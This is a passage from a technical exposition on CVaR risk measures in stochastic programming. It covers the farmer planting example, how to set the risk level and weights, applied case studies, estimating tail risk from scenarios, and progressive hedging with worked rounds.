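|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.06 | 170 / 80 / 250 | 108,390 | 48,820 |
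| 0.06 to 0.14 | 120 / 80 / 300 | 107,240 | 55,120 |
| 0.14 to 0.62 | 100 / 100 / 300 | 107,100 | 56,800 |
| 0.62 to 0.64 | 100 / 80 / 320 | 103,313 | 57,640 |
| 0.64 and above | 100 / 25 / 375 | 86,600 | 59,950 |

Nearly half the possible levels lead to the same plan. Then, between 0.61 and 0.65, the farmer moves 75 acres from corn to beets and loses a fifth of the mean profit. The worst-case plan becomes optimal slightly below 2/3, where the average year still has a little weight.

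A blend avoids this jump to the extreme. With λ = 1, β = 2 and α = 0.8, the best plan is 100/100/300 again. Its expected cost is −107,100 and its CVaR is −56,800, so the objective is

−107,100 + 2 × (−56,800) = −220,700.

The optimum of −220,700 matches the one in mpi-sppy's documentation for the same settings, so it is a useful test for a new program. The best-mean plan scores −206,030 on this objective and the worst-case plan −206,500. The optimum isn't an amount of money that anyone pays or receives, because the weights in the objective add up to 3.

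With λ = 1 and α = 0.8, any β from about 0.18 to 4.5, including the software's default of 1, gives 100/100/300. The solution becomes more cautious only if the farmer values a dollar in the worst year at more than about $4.50 of mean profit.

A limit on CVaR is more natural for the farmer who owes 50,000 at the end of the season. Requiring a profit of at least 50,000 in the worst year means limiting CVaR to at most −50,000 at α = 0.8. The optimal plan is then about 156 acres of wheat, 94 of corn and 250 of beets, with a mean profit of 108,292, which is 98 below the maximum. Planting for average yields also covers the debt, but its mean profit is 1,150 below the maximum.

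A blend would probably have missed this plan, because the plan is optimal there only when β is exactly 1/12, and even then it ties with the two corner solutions it lies between, 170/80/250 and 150/100/250. As β changes, the solution of a linear model jumps from corner to corner, whereas a limit can give a plan anywhere between them. If the limit were set above 59,950, a solver would report the model as infeasible, because no plan earns more than that in a bad year.

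### Setting the level, the weights and the limit

The electricity-purchasing study states that there is no clear rule for setting α and λ. Its users knew the risk-neutral model well, so they fixed λ and looked at how the expected tail profit changed with α.

Varying α has a drawback, however, because it changes the risk measure as well as the plan. Sharma and Lau solved their import model at eight levels from 0.5 to 0.99, with equal weights on the mean and CVaR. The reported CVaR rose from 75,629 to 89,400, while the expected cost of operating after a disruption stayed at 56,673 and the number of routes the planner committed to stayed at 21. CVaR rose because it was averaged over a smaller and worse share of the same outcomes, but someone looking only at the CVaR column might think that the plans had become riskier.

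It therefore seems better to settle α early and then vary β or the limit. The scenarios restrict the choice of α. Sharma and Lau require the tail to contain at least two complete scenarios, ranked by their cost under the risk-neutral plan. With their nine scenarios, this gives α = 0.80. At 0.85, two scenarios tied for the highest cost fill the tail, so CVaR equals that cost. They fixed the rule before solving the cautious model, which prevents a planner from choosing α to get the answer they want.

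For S equally likely scenarios, the rule means α ≤ 1 − 2/S. The farmer's three scenarios allow a level of at most 1/3, and a level of 0.95 needs at least 40 scenarios. Two is a low minimum, since an average of two costs depends heavily on each of them. The rule also doesn't depend on which outcomes would hurt the planner. A business that could survive one poor year in ten but not two might reasonably average over the worst fifth, if it has enough scenarios.

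An organisation that already has a VaR limit can look for the CVaR level that gives the same value. This level will be lower than the VaR level, because CVaR averages the costs beyond VaR. In a credit-risk example that Sarykalin and colleagues cite, CVaR at 0.95 equalled VaR at 0.99. Keeping 0.99 when switching to CVaR would have unintentionally tightened the requirement.

To set the CVaR limit, Patrón and colleagues suggest first solving the risk-neutral problem and computing the CVaR of its solution. Any looser limit would have no effect. The planner then tightens the limit in steps and records the expected cost each time. Sweeping over β produces a similar list, but without some of the plans between the corners. Either way, the planner chooses between specific plans with known costs, as in the farmer's first table, and can stop where the next step costs too much.

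### What caution cost in recent studies

Patrón and colleagues applied a CVaR limit to the design of a plant that makes hydrogen for an iron furnace. The designer chooses the size of the equipment before knowing electricity prices, and the operator then decides when to buy power and when to use stored hydrogen. They used 35 price scenarios and α = 0.95. The first four columns below are their results, in millions of dollars, for a plant whose operator learns the prices at the start of the year. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

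| CVaR limit | Expected total cost | CVaR of operating cost | Capital cost | CVaR of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.735 | 5.810 | 0.369 | 6.179 |
| 5.800 | 2.736 | 5.800 | 0.379 | 6.179 |
| 5.750 | 2.748 | 5.750 | 0.450 | 6.200 |
| 5.700 | 2.776 | 5.700 | 0.542 | 6.242 |

By their figures, the tightest limit raises the expected cost by $41,000 and lowers CVaR by $110,000. As with the farmer, later reductions in CVaR cost more per dollar than early ones. The first $10,000 reduction adds about $1,000 to the expected cost, while the last $50,000 adds $28,000. The reductions come from bigger equipment, including almost four times as much hydrogen storage.

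But the limit applies only to operating cost, on the reasoning that only electricity prices are uncertain. Capital cost is the same in every scenario, so it adds its full amount to the CVaR of total cost. It also rises by $173,000 as the limit tightens. Including it reverses the conclusion, because the most cautious plant then costs more than the risk-neutral one both on average and in the worst 5% of cases. A CVaR limit should cover every cost that the plan can change, including the certain ones. A blended objective can safely use the CVaR of recourse cost alone, provided the first-stage cost appears separately with the full weight λ + β, as in Sharma and Lau's model.

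A fairer test is to judge both plans on scenarios that were not used to choose either one. *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty* (Baranowski and Bauer, 2026) reports such a test for four machines with uncertain remaining useful life (RUL). A schedule assigns each machine to one of six periods or leaves it without maintenance, so there are at most 2,401 schedules, few enough to check them all. Baranowski and Bauer compared the schedule with the lowest expected cost to the one that minimised expected cost + 0.5 × CVaR at α = 0.90. They chose each schedule using 300 scenarios and measured the results on 2,000 new ones.

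In the best case, the cautious schedule lowered CVaR by 13.4% and raised the mean cost by only 0.2 units. This happened when the estimates of remaining life were fairly accurate and the workshop could service at least two machines per period. On average, 57.5% of the machines moved to a different period. With very uncertain estimates, the change in CVaR ranged from 0.4% worse to 0.5% better, and when the workshop could take three machines at once, the two objectives gave identical schedules.

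They interpret this to mean that caution helps only if the planner can tell which machines are urgent and has room to move them. Ten repetitions on a synthetic fleet can't settle whether that is right, but it fits the farmer's case, where the first step towards caution costs little because the farmer has other crops to plant and knows their yields in a bad year. A planner with no good alternatives will get the same plan from either objective.

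Khojaste and colleagues measured the benefit in unmet electricity demand rather than CVaR. Over 17 simulated years, applying CVaR at level 0.9 to hourly costs cut unmet demand by 61% and raised total cost by 11%. At level 0.99, unmet demand fell by 85% and total cost rose by 35%. In 2021, which came after the data used to fit the model, the 0.9 policy was cheaper than the risk-neutral one, at 14,884 against 16,151, because it avoided most of a large shortfall. It was again more expensive in 2022 and 2023.

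They also tried capping average unmet demand without using CVaR. This cut unmet demand by 42% and raised total cost by just 0.1%. The cap reduces unmet demand less than CVaR does, but it costs much less relative to the reduction. When the planner is mainly concerned about something specific, such as power cuts, constraining that quantity may work better than being cautious about cost in general.

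### Objections to CVaR as a guide to decisions

One complaint is that CVaR does not depend on how good the good outcomes are. At α = 1/3, the farmer's CVaR would be the same if the good year earned 117,500 instead of 147,000, so a planner who uses pure CVaR could throw away 29,500 in one year out of three without changing the objective. This is a serious fault, but the blend largely fixes it. Even a small λ makes the solver choose the better of two plans with equal CVaR and stops the wasteful recourse described earlier.

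Within the tail, CVaR is risk-neutral, like the mean, and the blend does not fix this. At α = 1/3, a plan that earned 30,000 in the bad year and 144,300 in the average year would have the same CVaR as the middle plan, which earns 56,800 and 117,500. Mixed CVaR can put extra weight on the very worst outcomes, but the planner must then choose more levels and weights.

Decision theorists object more fundamentally that CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. In that theory, a planner gives each outcome a utility and chooses the option with the highest average utility. Independence requires that someone who prefers option A to option B still prefers A when an equal chance of some third outcome is added to both.

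Suppose a firm can pay a fixed fee of 4 to maintain a machine, or pay for repairs, which will cost 0 or 6 with equal probability. At α = 0.5 the CVaR of the fee is 4 and the CVaR of repairs is 6, so the firm takes the fee. Now suppose there is an even chance that the firm will scrap the machine first and pay nothing under either option. The fee then costs 4 or 0 with equal probability, and its CVaR is still 4. Repairs cost 6 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, so their CVaR, the average over the worst half of outcomes, is 3. The firm now prefers to pay for repairs, although the chance of scrapping is the same for both options and does not affect which is better if the machine stays.

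One reply is that people break the axiom too. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people do, and some of them stand by their answers after learning of the conflict. That makes CVaR a plausible description of how people choose, but does little to justify it as advice. If the machine stays, the firm will wish it had taken the fee. Such reversals matter most when a planner makes decisions in several stages.

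A better reply starts from the cause of the violation, which is that CVaR adjusts y to each option. For a fixed y, the expression y + E[max(0, X − y)]/(1 − α) is an ordinary expected value, and Sun and colleagues describe its overrun term as a "regret", meaning the negative of a utility. Ranking options by this expected value satisfies independence. With y fixed at 4, for example, the fee scores 4 in both situations, while repairs score 6 in the first and 5 in the second, so the firm takes the fee both times.

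A planner with a natural threshold in money can therefore fix y at that threshold and still satisfy the axiom. The farmer who owes 50,000 could minimise expected cost plus a penalty on any shortfall below a profit of 50,000. The model is still linear, and any penalty above 25 cents per dollar of shortfall gives the same 156/94/250 plan as the CVaR limit. This seems preferable whenever such a threshold exists. CVaR is more useful when the planner has no threshold and can say only that the worst tenth of outcomes matters more than the rest.

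The remaining objection is that α has no natural value, so the analyst's choice of a number can decide the plan. This is true, and in the farmer's problem, values of 0.60 and 0.65 both sound moderate but lead to mean profits of 107,100 and 86,600. Expected utility has the same difficulty, since someone has to choose the shape of the utility function. Even using the plain mean involves choosing to treat a dollar as equally valuable in every scenario.

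The effect of α varies from problem to problem and can be found with a sweep. In Sharma and Lau's problem, the expected cost is the same at every level from 0.5 to 0.99. The farmer's planting plan is the same at every level from 0.14 to 0.62. Where the plan does change sharply, the analyst should show the decision-maker the plans on both sides of the change. A farmer may have no opinion about whether α should be 0.60 or 0.65, but will probably have a firm one about whether to give up 20,500 a year on average to earn 3,150 more in a bad year.

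## Building scenarios that represent the tail

Of N equally likely scenarios, about (1 − α)N fall in the tail. With 1,000 scenarios, that is 50 at α = 0.95 and 10 at α = 0.99. An estimate of expected cost uses all 1,000, so estimating CVaR to the same accuracy requires more scenarios.

Each scenario in the tail also has a large influence on CVaR. If costs lie between 0 and B, changing one of N scenarios moves the mean by at most B/N. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, proves that it can move CVaR by as much as B/((1 − α)N). With 1,000 scenarios at α = 0.99, that is a tenth of the range of costs, compared with a thousandth for the mean. Sharma and Lau's minimum of two tail scenarios stops CVaR from simply equalling the worst-case cost, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate.

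### The size of the error

The standard error of an estimate measures how far it typically falls from the true value. For a mean, it is the standard deviation of the cost divided by √N. For CVaR with a large N, a result in Hu (2025), in *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management*, gives

standard error = standard deviation of max(0, X − VaR) / ((1 − α)√N).

The formula follows from the minimisation formula for CVaR. With y fixed at VaR, CVaR is the average of y + max(0, X − y)/(1 − α), so its estimate has the standard error of a sample average. The planner also has to estimate y, but a small error in y barely changes the result because the average is nearly flat around its minimum.

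Suppose a plan's cost follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the planner draws 1,000 scenarios:

| Level α | True CVaR | Scenarios in the tail | Standard error | Scenarios needed to match the mean's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 100 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 116.0 | 500 | 0.74 | 1,360 |
| 0.90 | 135.1 | 100 | 1.22 | 3,710 |
| 0.95 | 141.3 | 50 | 1.56 | 6,080 |
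| 0.99 | 153.3 | 10 | 2.90 | 21,050 |

At α = 0.99, a 95% confidence interval extends about 5.7 either side of the estimate, compared with 1.2 for the mean. The 5.7 figure is only a rough guide, because a large-sample formula is not very reliable with ten scenarios in the tail.

CVaR needs more scenarios when costs follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. It then needs 2/(1 − α) − 1 times as many as the mean does, or 199 times as many at α = 0.99. This fits the general rule in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (Deo and Murthy, 2023) that the number of scenarios required grows in inverse proportion to the tail share. The formula fails when the tail is so heavy that the variance of the cost is infinite. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proves that the worst-case error can then shrink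 in proportion to 1/∛N, or more slowly. At the cube-root rate, halving the error takes eight times as many scenarios instead of four.

Unlike a planner who simulates scenarios, one who relies on historical records cannot draw more. Deo and Murthy cite an example from *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (2015) in which an investor chooses among 100 stocks and measures CVaR at α = 0.975. The investor needs about 14 years of observations to reduce the relative error in the portfolio's CVaR to 10%.

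### Why the reported optimum is too low

Minimising CVaR over a sample favours plans that happened to do well in that sample. To see how large this effect can be, suppose the grower with two barns does not know the probabilities and relies on two past seasons, counted as equally likely. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of a plan is then the larger of its two losses.

With probability 2/9, the two seasons include a fire in each barn, and the grower splits the hay evenly and reports a CVaR of 3. Otherwise at least one barn has no fire on record, and the grower stores everything there and reports a CVaR of 0. The reported CVaR therefore averages 0.67. But the true CVaR of using one barn is 4, so the grower's plans have a true CVaR of about 3.8 on average. The best plan, the even split, has a true CVaR of 3.

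In any problem, the optimal value found from a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest true CVaR. In each sample, the solver's optimum is at most the sample objective of the truly best plan with y set to that plan's true VaR. Because this plan and y are the same for every sample, their sample objective averages to the plan's true CVaR over many samples. The average gap between the sample optimum and the lowest true CVaR narrows as the sample grows.

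Part of the bias remains when there is only one plan, because the solver also fits y to the sample. For example, with two independent draws from the equally likely costs 1, 2 and 6, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.5 averages 4.111, but the true value is 4.667.

In an extreme case, the sample problem has no solution. Kondor, Pafka and Nagy, in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, find that this can happen with expected shortfall when there are too few observations for the number of assets. If one portfolio happened to beat another in every recorded period, selling the second short to buy more of the first looks like a riskless profit. The larger this position, the lower the CVaR appears, without limit.

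### Testing a fixed plan on new scenarios

The remedy is to judge the plan on scenarios that played no part in choosing it:

1. Fix the first-stage plan.
2. Draw a new and preferably much larger set of scenarios.
3. Find the cheapest recourse in each scenario separately and record the total cost.
4. Compute VaR and CVaR from these costs. A 95% confidence interval is CVaR plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the test sample supplying the standard deviation in the formula above.
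5. Solve the original problem again with other samples, and test each of the resulting plans.

Testing a plan takes much less computation than optimising one, because once the plan is fixed each scenario is a small, separate problem. Baranowski and Bauer's maintenance study had 30 scenarios in the tail for choosing schedules and 200 for testing them. A planner comparing two plans should test both on the same scenarios, so that most of the sampling error cancels out.

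Recomputing y as the VaR of the test scenarios slightly underestimates CVaR on average, for the reason just given. Keeping the plan's y slightly overestimates it on average, because any y other than the true minimiser raises the expression, so this estimate is safer to report. If the two estimates are far apart, the test sample is too small.

Repeating the procedure also shows how much a longer list of scenarios could improve the solution. The average of the reported optima is a low estimate of the best possible CVaR, and the average of the test results is a high one. For the grower these are 0.67 and 3.8, so two seasons are clearly too few. If they were 2.9 and 3.1, more scenarios would hardly help.

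The plans may differ from one sample to the next. This is harmless if they all do about equally well in the tests, since it means the problem has many near-optimal plans, but it is a warning if their test results differ too.

With historical data, the planner has to hold back some records for the test, which leaves fewer for choosing the plan. Testing twenty plans on the same held-back records and keeping the best one brings back the optimistic bias.

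### Importance sampling

When the planner has a probability model to draw from, importance sampling can represent the tail with fewer scenarios. The planner draws from a different distribution in which costly outcomes are more common, then corrects for this by multiplying each scenario's weight by the ratio of its true probability to its sampling probability.

Suppose a pump fails with probability 0.01. If the planner draws 1,000 scenarios at random, the pump fails in about ten of them. The planner could instead draw 500 scenarios with a failure and 500 without. Each failure scenario gets a probability of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and each of the others gets 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The total probability of failure is still 0.01, but the sample now contains 500 different failures. The CVaR model needs no changes because it already allows unequal scenario probabilities.

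Scenarios for the tail are hard to build because different plans have different costly outcomes. A fire in barn A matters only to a grower who keeps hay there. Deo, Murthy and Sarker (2022), in *Combining Retrospective Approximation with Importance Sampling for Optimising Conditional Value at Risk*, describe this as a circularity, because a good sampling distribution depends on the optimal plan, which the planner is trying to find.

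They avoid this by alternating between solving the problem and adjusting the sampling distribution. They first solve the problem roughly on a small sample, adjust the distribution to suit that solution, then solve more precisely on a larger sample, starting from the previous solution. To sample the tail, they draw ordinary scenarios and stretch them outwards, the largest components most. This works because, for many common distributions, moderately bad outcomes follow the same pattern as very bad ones.

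They tested the method on a simulated investment portfolio, counting the scenarios needed to find a plan whose true CVaR was within 1% of the lowest possible:

| Tail share 1 − α | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 5,500 | about 600 |
| 0.3% | about 28,000 | 1,175 |

The saving grows as the tail gets smaller, when planners need it most. But the test used a known distribution. To compute the weights, a planner must know how probable each scenario is, and a list of historical records doesn't provide that. A poorly chosen sampling distribution can also make the estimate worse, because a costly outcome that it rarely produces gets a very large weight when it does appear.

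*Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) samples scenarios from the least favourable probabilities in the dual form of CVaR. These probabilities concentrate on the tail, so most of the sampled scenarios are tail scenarios.

### Reducing a long list

In scenario reduction, the planner starts with a long list of scenarios, perhaps hundreds of days of prices and demand, and wants a short list that leads to nearly the same plan.

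The usual way to reduce the number of scenarios is clustering, which groups similar scenarios and replaces each group with its average or a typical member. This tends to lose the extremes. Suppose a plant can supply 130 units, and two scenarios have demands of 110 and 140. Their average is 125, so merging them removes the shortage. Picking a typical member has much the same effect, because extreme scenarios are rare and usually end up in a group of milder ones, where their probability is added to that of a mild representative.

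Scenarios with similar data can also have different costs. In *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework*, Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give an example of two similar-looking days whose costs to a power trader differ, and another of two days with very different demand and prices that cost the trader about the same.

It is therefore more useful to ask which scenarios can affect the decision. *Problem-driven scenario generation* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2015) defines the risk region as the set of scenarios that fall in the tail for at least one permitted plan. Under some technical conditions, the planner can merge all the scenarios outside that region into one without changing any plan's CVaR. For the farmer, higher yields never raise the cost, so the good year is the cheapest under every plan. At α = 1/3, the farmer could replace the good year's yields with any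 others at least as high as an average year's, and every plan would have the same CVaR.

Their sampling method keeps drawing until it has enough scenarios in the risk region, and merges those that fall outside it. *Scenario generation for single-period portfolio selection problems with tail risk measures* (2015), a follow-up, applies the method to investment portfolios, where it generally gave better and more stable plans than ordinary sampling. Merging caused almost no error when the scenario set was a reasonable size. The method works best when constraints rule out many plans, because fewer scenarios can then reach the tail.

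The drawback is that someone has to work out the risk region for each kind of problem. Merging can also distort the expected cost in a blended objective, unless the cost is linear in the uncertain quantities.

Zhuang and colleagues avoid this analysis by using a trial plan. They start with a short list from ordinary clustering, solve for a plan, and compute that plan's cost in every scenario on the long list. They then use an integer program to choose a new short list and its weights, so that the plan's objective value on the short list is as close as possible to its value on the long list. They solve again with the new list, repeat the cycle several times, and keep the short list whose plan does best on the long list.

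They tried this on a virtual power plant, a wind farm and a battery that trade electricity as one unit. The operator commits to trades a day ahead and corrects them during the day at worse prices. Each scenario is a day of net demand and prices in 15-minute steps, and the objective is expected cost + 0.5 × CVaR at α = 0.95. They cut 400 scenarios to 20 and measured the optimality gap, the percentage by which the resulting plan's objective exceeds the best possible on all 400:

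| Method | Worst 19 scenarios kept | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues' method | 3 | 0.73% |
| Five clustering methods | 0 | 1.37% to 2.74% |
| A method that looks only at the tail | 9 | 8.86% |

None of the clustering methods kept any of the worst scenarios. The tail-only method kept the most of them but performed worst, because a reduced scenario set has to represent every term in the objective, and this method neglected the expected cost.

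The gain over the best clustering method is modest here, at 0.64 percentage points. It was much larger in a smaller test that cut 100 scenarios to ten, with a gap of 0.50% against 6.83%. Both results come from one problem, and the 400-scenario version took only about four minutes to solve in full, so reduction was hardly necessary. Reduction is useful mainly for larger problems, where the full solution isn't available for comparison.

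The optimality gap is also calculated as if the long list were the true distribution. With 400 scenarios at α = 0.95, only 20 are in the tail, so a planner should still test the final plan on new scenarios.

### When the probability model is wrong

More scenarios reduce sampling error, but they do not correct errors in the model that generated them. Suppose costs follow an exponential distribution that starts at 80, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the planner fits a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. At α = 0.99, the true CVaR is 192.1, while the normal model gives 153.3. A million scenarios from the normal model would reduce the standard error to 0.09, but the estimate would still be almost 39 too low. Testing on fresh scenarios from the same model would not reveal this error.

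The farmer's list has a similar weakness, because its worst yields are only 20% below average. In a drought that cut yields by 40%, with prices unchanged, the best-mean plan would lose 11,710 and the plan for α = 1/3 (100/100/300) would lose 10,900. The cautious plan's advantage over the best-mean plan would be only 810 in this drought, compared with 7,980 in the bad year on the list.

CVaR is also more sensitive to such errors than the mean. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. If the assumed and true distributions are a distance d apart, and a unit change in the data changes the plan's cost by at most L, the error in the expected cost is at most L × d. For CVaR, the limit is L × d/(1 − α). With L = 10, an average error of 1 unit in demand shifts the mean cost by at most 10, but it could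 shift CVaR at α = 0.99 by up to 1,000 if all the error falls in the tail.

### Are CVaR-optimal plans fragile?

*Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn, 2009) concludes that portfolios chosen by CVaR are unreliable because optimisation magnifies errors in the estimated CVaR and mean. Heavier tails make the problem worse. *Doubly Robust Mean-CVaR Portfolio* (2023) adds that small changes in the chosen CVaR level can substantially alter the portfolio. The strongest theoretical result is in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which constructs a heavy-tailed problem with two options, one strictly better than the other. Changing a single observation can reverse the choice between them, and the probability of drawing a sample this sensitive falls only slowly as the sample size grows.

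Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, reach a conclusion more favourable to expected shortfall. They find that if a plan minimises expected shortfall under the assumed model, its expected shortfall generally stays about the same when the true model is slightly different. Plans that minimise VaR generally lack this stability.

For example, in the two-barn problem at α = 2/3, a grower who minimises VaR stores all the hay in one barn, for a VaR of 0. If the probability of a fire in that barn is really 0.34 instead of 1/3, the VaR jumps to 6. The even split, which minimises CVaR, has a CVaR of 3 in both cases. Minimising VaR pushes large losses just beyond the threshold, so a small error in their estimated probability can raise the VaR sharply.

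These findings are compatible. Embrechts and colleagues show that small errors in the model usually have small consequences, while Lim and colleagues point out that the errors from estimating a model with limited data are often not small. The first finding is a good reason to prefer CVaR to VaR, but it offers little reassurance to an investor who has only three years of data on 100 stocks.

Several remedies make plans less sensitive to the data. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) steers the optimiser away from portfolios whose mean and CVaR are hard to estimate. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proposes splitting the data into blocks, capping extreme costs, and taking the median of the blocks' results. This limits the damage from corrupted records but isn't yet practical for plans with many variables. Capping also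 seems risky unless the planner suspects the extreme records are mistakes, since CVaR is meant to capture genuine extremes.

Distributionally robust optimisation deals with model error more directly, by minimising the highest CVaR over a set of plausible distributions. The set might contain every distribution within a Wasserstein distance d of the scenario list. Unlike the reweighting in the dual form, this allows for outcomes that aren't on the list, such as the farmer's drought. Fairbrother and colleagues mention another version for portfolios, which fixes the distribution of each asset's return but not how the returns move together.

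For the Wasserstein set, the limit above gives a simple way to be safe. The worst-case CVaR is at most

CVaR on the list + L × d/(1 − α),

so the planner can minimise this sum, where L is each plan's own sensitivity to the data. Plans that are less exposed to the uncertain quantities pay a smaller penalty. If L is the same for every plan, the penalty raises the reported risk but leaves the choice unchanged.

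The planner still has to choose d, and the scenarios alone cannot determine it. If d is too small, it offers little protection, and if it is too large, the penalty outweighs what the data show. A practical check is to build scenario sets from two or three models that experts find believable, solve for a plan under each, and test every plan under all the models. A plan that performs tolerably well under every model may be a better choice than one that is optimal under a single model.

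## How progressive hedging splits a problem by scenario

Covering the tail properly can take thousands of scenarios, which can make the extensive form too large to solve. Progressive hedging avoids building the extensive form by solving each scenario separately. Rockafellar and Wets designed the algorithm to minimise expected cost and described it in a 1987 working paper, which appeared in a journal in 1991. The version for CVaR adds one variable and otherwise works the same way.

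### One round

Each scenario gets its own copy of the plan, and the copies must agree wherever nonanticipativity requires it. In the farmer's problem, only the acreages must agree. Bareilles, Laguel and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Progressive Hedging methods for Multi-stage Stochastic Programming* that last-stage decisions never have to agree, so these decisions don't need the multipliers described below.

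If we simply dropped the requirement to agree, each scenario would return its hindsight plan. Progressive hedging replaces the requirement with two extra terms in each scenario's cost. A round starts with a common plan x̄ and a set of prices w_s for each scenario, and has three steps:

1. For each scenario, minimise f_s(x) + w_s·x + (r/2)|x − x̄|² under that scenario's constraints. Call the answer x_s.
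2. Replace x̄ with the average of the answers, Σ p_s x_s.
3. Add r(x_s − x̄) to w_s, using the new x̄.

Here w_s·x is price times quantity, summed over the decisions, and |x − x̄|² is the sum of the squared differences. The penalty r is positive and strongly affects how many rounds the algorithm needs. The algorithm usually starts from the average of the hindsight plans, with all prices at zero.

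If a scenario's solution is above the average across scenarios, its multiplier increases, which makes larger values less favourable in that scenario's next subproblem. If the solution is below the average, the multiplier decreases. A negative multiplier favours larger values.

When there are more than two stages, step 2 averages only over scenarios that the planner can't yet tell apart. Suppose two scenarios with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 look the same when the second decision is due, and their solutions for that decision are 10 and 20. Their common decision is (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20)/0.5 = 16.

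The prices always average to zero over each such group, because they start at zero and step 3 adds r times the deviations from the group's average, whose own average is zero. They therefore cancel for any plan that all the scenarios share, so they change the cost of differences between the scenarios' plans without changing the expected cost of any plan the planner could carry out.

The penalty makes a linear scenario problem quadratic, so the solver must handle quadratic objectives. Later rounds take less work to set up because, once the square is expanded, only the coefficients of x change from one round to the next. *Progressive Hedging*, a tutorial for the Julia modelling language JuMP, updates those coefficients without rebuilding the model.

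The planner can stop after any round and use x̄ as a provisional plan. If the constraints differ between scenarios, x̄ may break some of them, because each scenario's answer has to satisfy only that scenario's constraints. The farmer doesn't have this problem because the 500-acre limit is the same every year.

### Rounds worked by hand

Suppose a town orders x truckloads of road salt before winter. It needs 2 truckloads in a mild winter and 10 in a severe one, and the two are equally likely. A wrong order costs (x − 2)² in a mild winter and 3(x − 10)² in a severe one.

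The expected cost is lowest where the slopes of the two costs, 2(x − 2) and 6(x − 10), average to zero. This gives x = 8 and an expected cost of (36 + 12)/2 = 24. The average of the hindsight orders is 6, which has an expected cost of 32.

Take r = 2, so the penalty is (x − x̄)². In round 1 the prices are zero and x̄ = 6:

- The mild winter's problem is to minimise (x − 2)² + (x − 6)², and the answer is 4.
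- The severe winter's problem is to minimise 3(x − 10)² + (x − 6)², and the answer is 9.
- The new average is 6.5, so the prices become 2 × (4 − 6.5) = −5 and 2 × (9 − 6.5) = 5.

In round 2 the mild winter's problem is to minimise (x − 2)² − 5x + (x − 6.5)². Setting the slope to zero gives 4x = 22, or x = 5.5. For the severe winter, 8x = 68 and x = 8.5. The average is 7, and the prices move to −8 and 8. Continuing in the same way:

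| Round | Mild winter's answer | Severe winter's answer | Common order x̄ | Prices | Expected cost of x̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0, 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | −5, 5 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 7 | −8, 8 | 26 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8.25 | 7.375 | −9.75, 9.75 | 24.78 |
| 4 | 7.125 | 8.125 | 7.625 | −10.75, 10.75 | 24.28 |
| Exact | 8 | 8 | 8 | −12, 12 | 24 |

Without the prices, the penalty would not make the two answers agree. If the prices stayed at zero, the common order would settle at 6.8 and the answers at 4.4 and 9.2, and more rounds would not bring them any closer.

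### What the prices measure

Rockafellar and Wets call w an information price system. If the town could change its order after the winter has begun, w_s would be the price per truckload added. The final price for a mild winter is −12, so cancelling a truckload costs 12. With 8 truckloads on order, cancelling one saves about 12, because the slope of (x − 2)² at 8 is 12. In a severe winter, an extra truckload costs 12 and saves about 12. The town therefore gains nothing from a small change in either case, and loses from a large one. In a mild winter, for example, cancelling all six surplus truckloads would save 36 and cost 72.

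The prices differ from the expected value of perfect information, which is a single total, 24 for the town. They are marginal, with one for each decision in each scenario, so they also show where foresight would be most useful.

The slope condition used for the exact answer explains why the final prices are −12 and 12. In general, a common plan is optimal in a convex problem if the scenarios' costs have slopes there that average to zero (Rockafellar, 2019, *Progressive Hedging in Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*). Where constraints bind, the slopes include their effect. Here, each scenario's final price is minus its slope. Rockafellar's slides subtract the price term instead of adding it, which reverses the sign of every price, so it's worth checking the convention before comparing results from two programs.

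For the farmer's best-mean plan, 170/80/250, one set of final prices in dollars per acre is:

| | Wheat | Corn | Sugar beets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad year | −85 | −1 | 41 |
| Average year | 0 | −34 | 185 |
| Good year | 85 | 35 | −226 |

Each column averages to zero. In an average year, moving an acre from wheat to beets would raise profit by 460 − 275 = 185, which is also the difference between the two prices.

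Once we subtract the farmer's price terms, the best-mean plan and the hindsight plan of 100/25/375 both earn 53,100 in a bad year. In each of the other two years, the hindsight plan also ties with the best-mean plan. A linear solver working year by year could therefore return three different plans, even with exactly the right prices. The quadratic penalty breaks each tie in favour of the plan nearest x̄.

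### When the algorithm converges

The convergence theorem of Rockafellar and Wets has three main conditions:

- Every scenario's cost is convex, and so is its set of permitted plans.
- An optimal plan exists.
- A constraint qualification holds, which guarantees that final prices exist.

Under these conditions, x̄ converges to an optimal plan, even if there are several, and w converges to a matching set of prices. This holds for any r > 0, any starting plan, and any starting prices that average to zero.

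The third condition, from Bareilles and colleagues, is that some common plan lies in the relative interior of every scenario's permitted set, which roughly means that it satisfies the inequalities with room to spare. Suppose, for example, that this condition fails because a plan consists of two numbers and the permitted sets of two scenarios are discs touching at a single point. That point is the only common plan, so it is optimal. But if the cost in both scenarios falls in the same direction along the discs' shared tangent line, no finite prices make that point the best choice in both, and the prices grow without limit. Problems with linear constraints and linear or convex quadratic costs, such as the farmer's, do not need this condition.

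The quantity that shrinks combines the error in the plan with the error in the prices:

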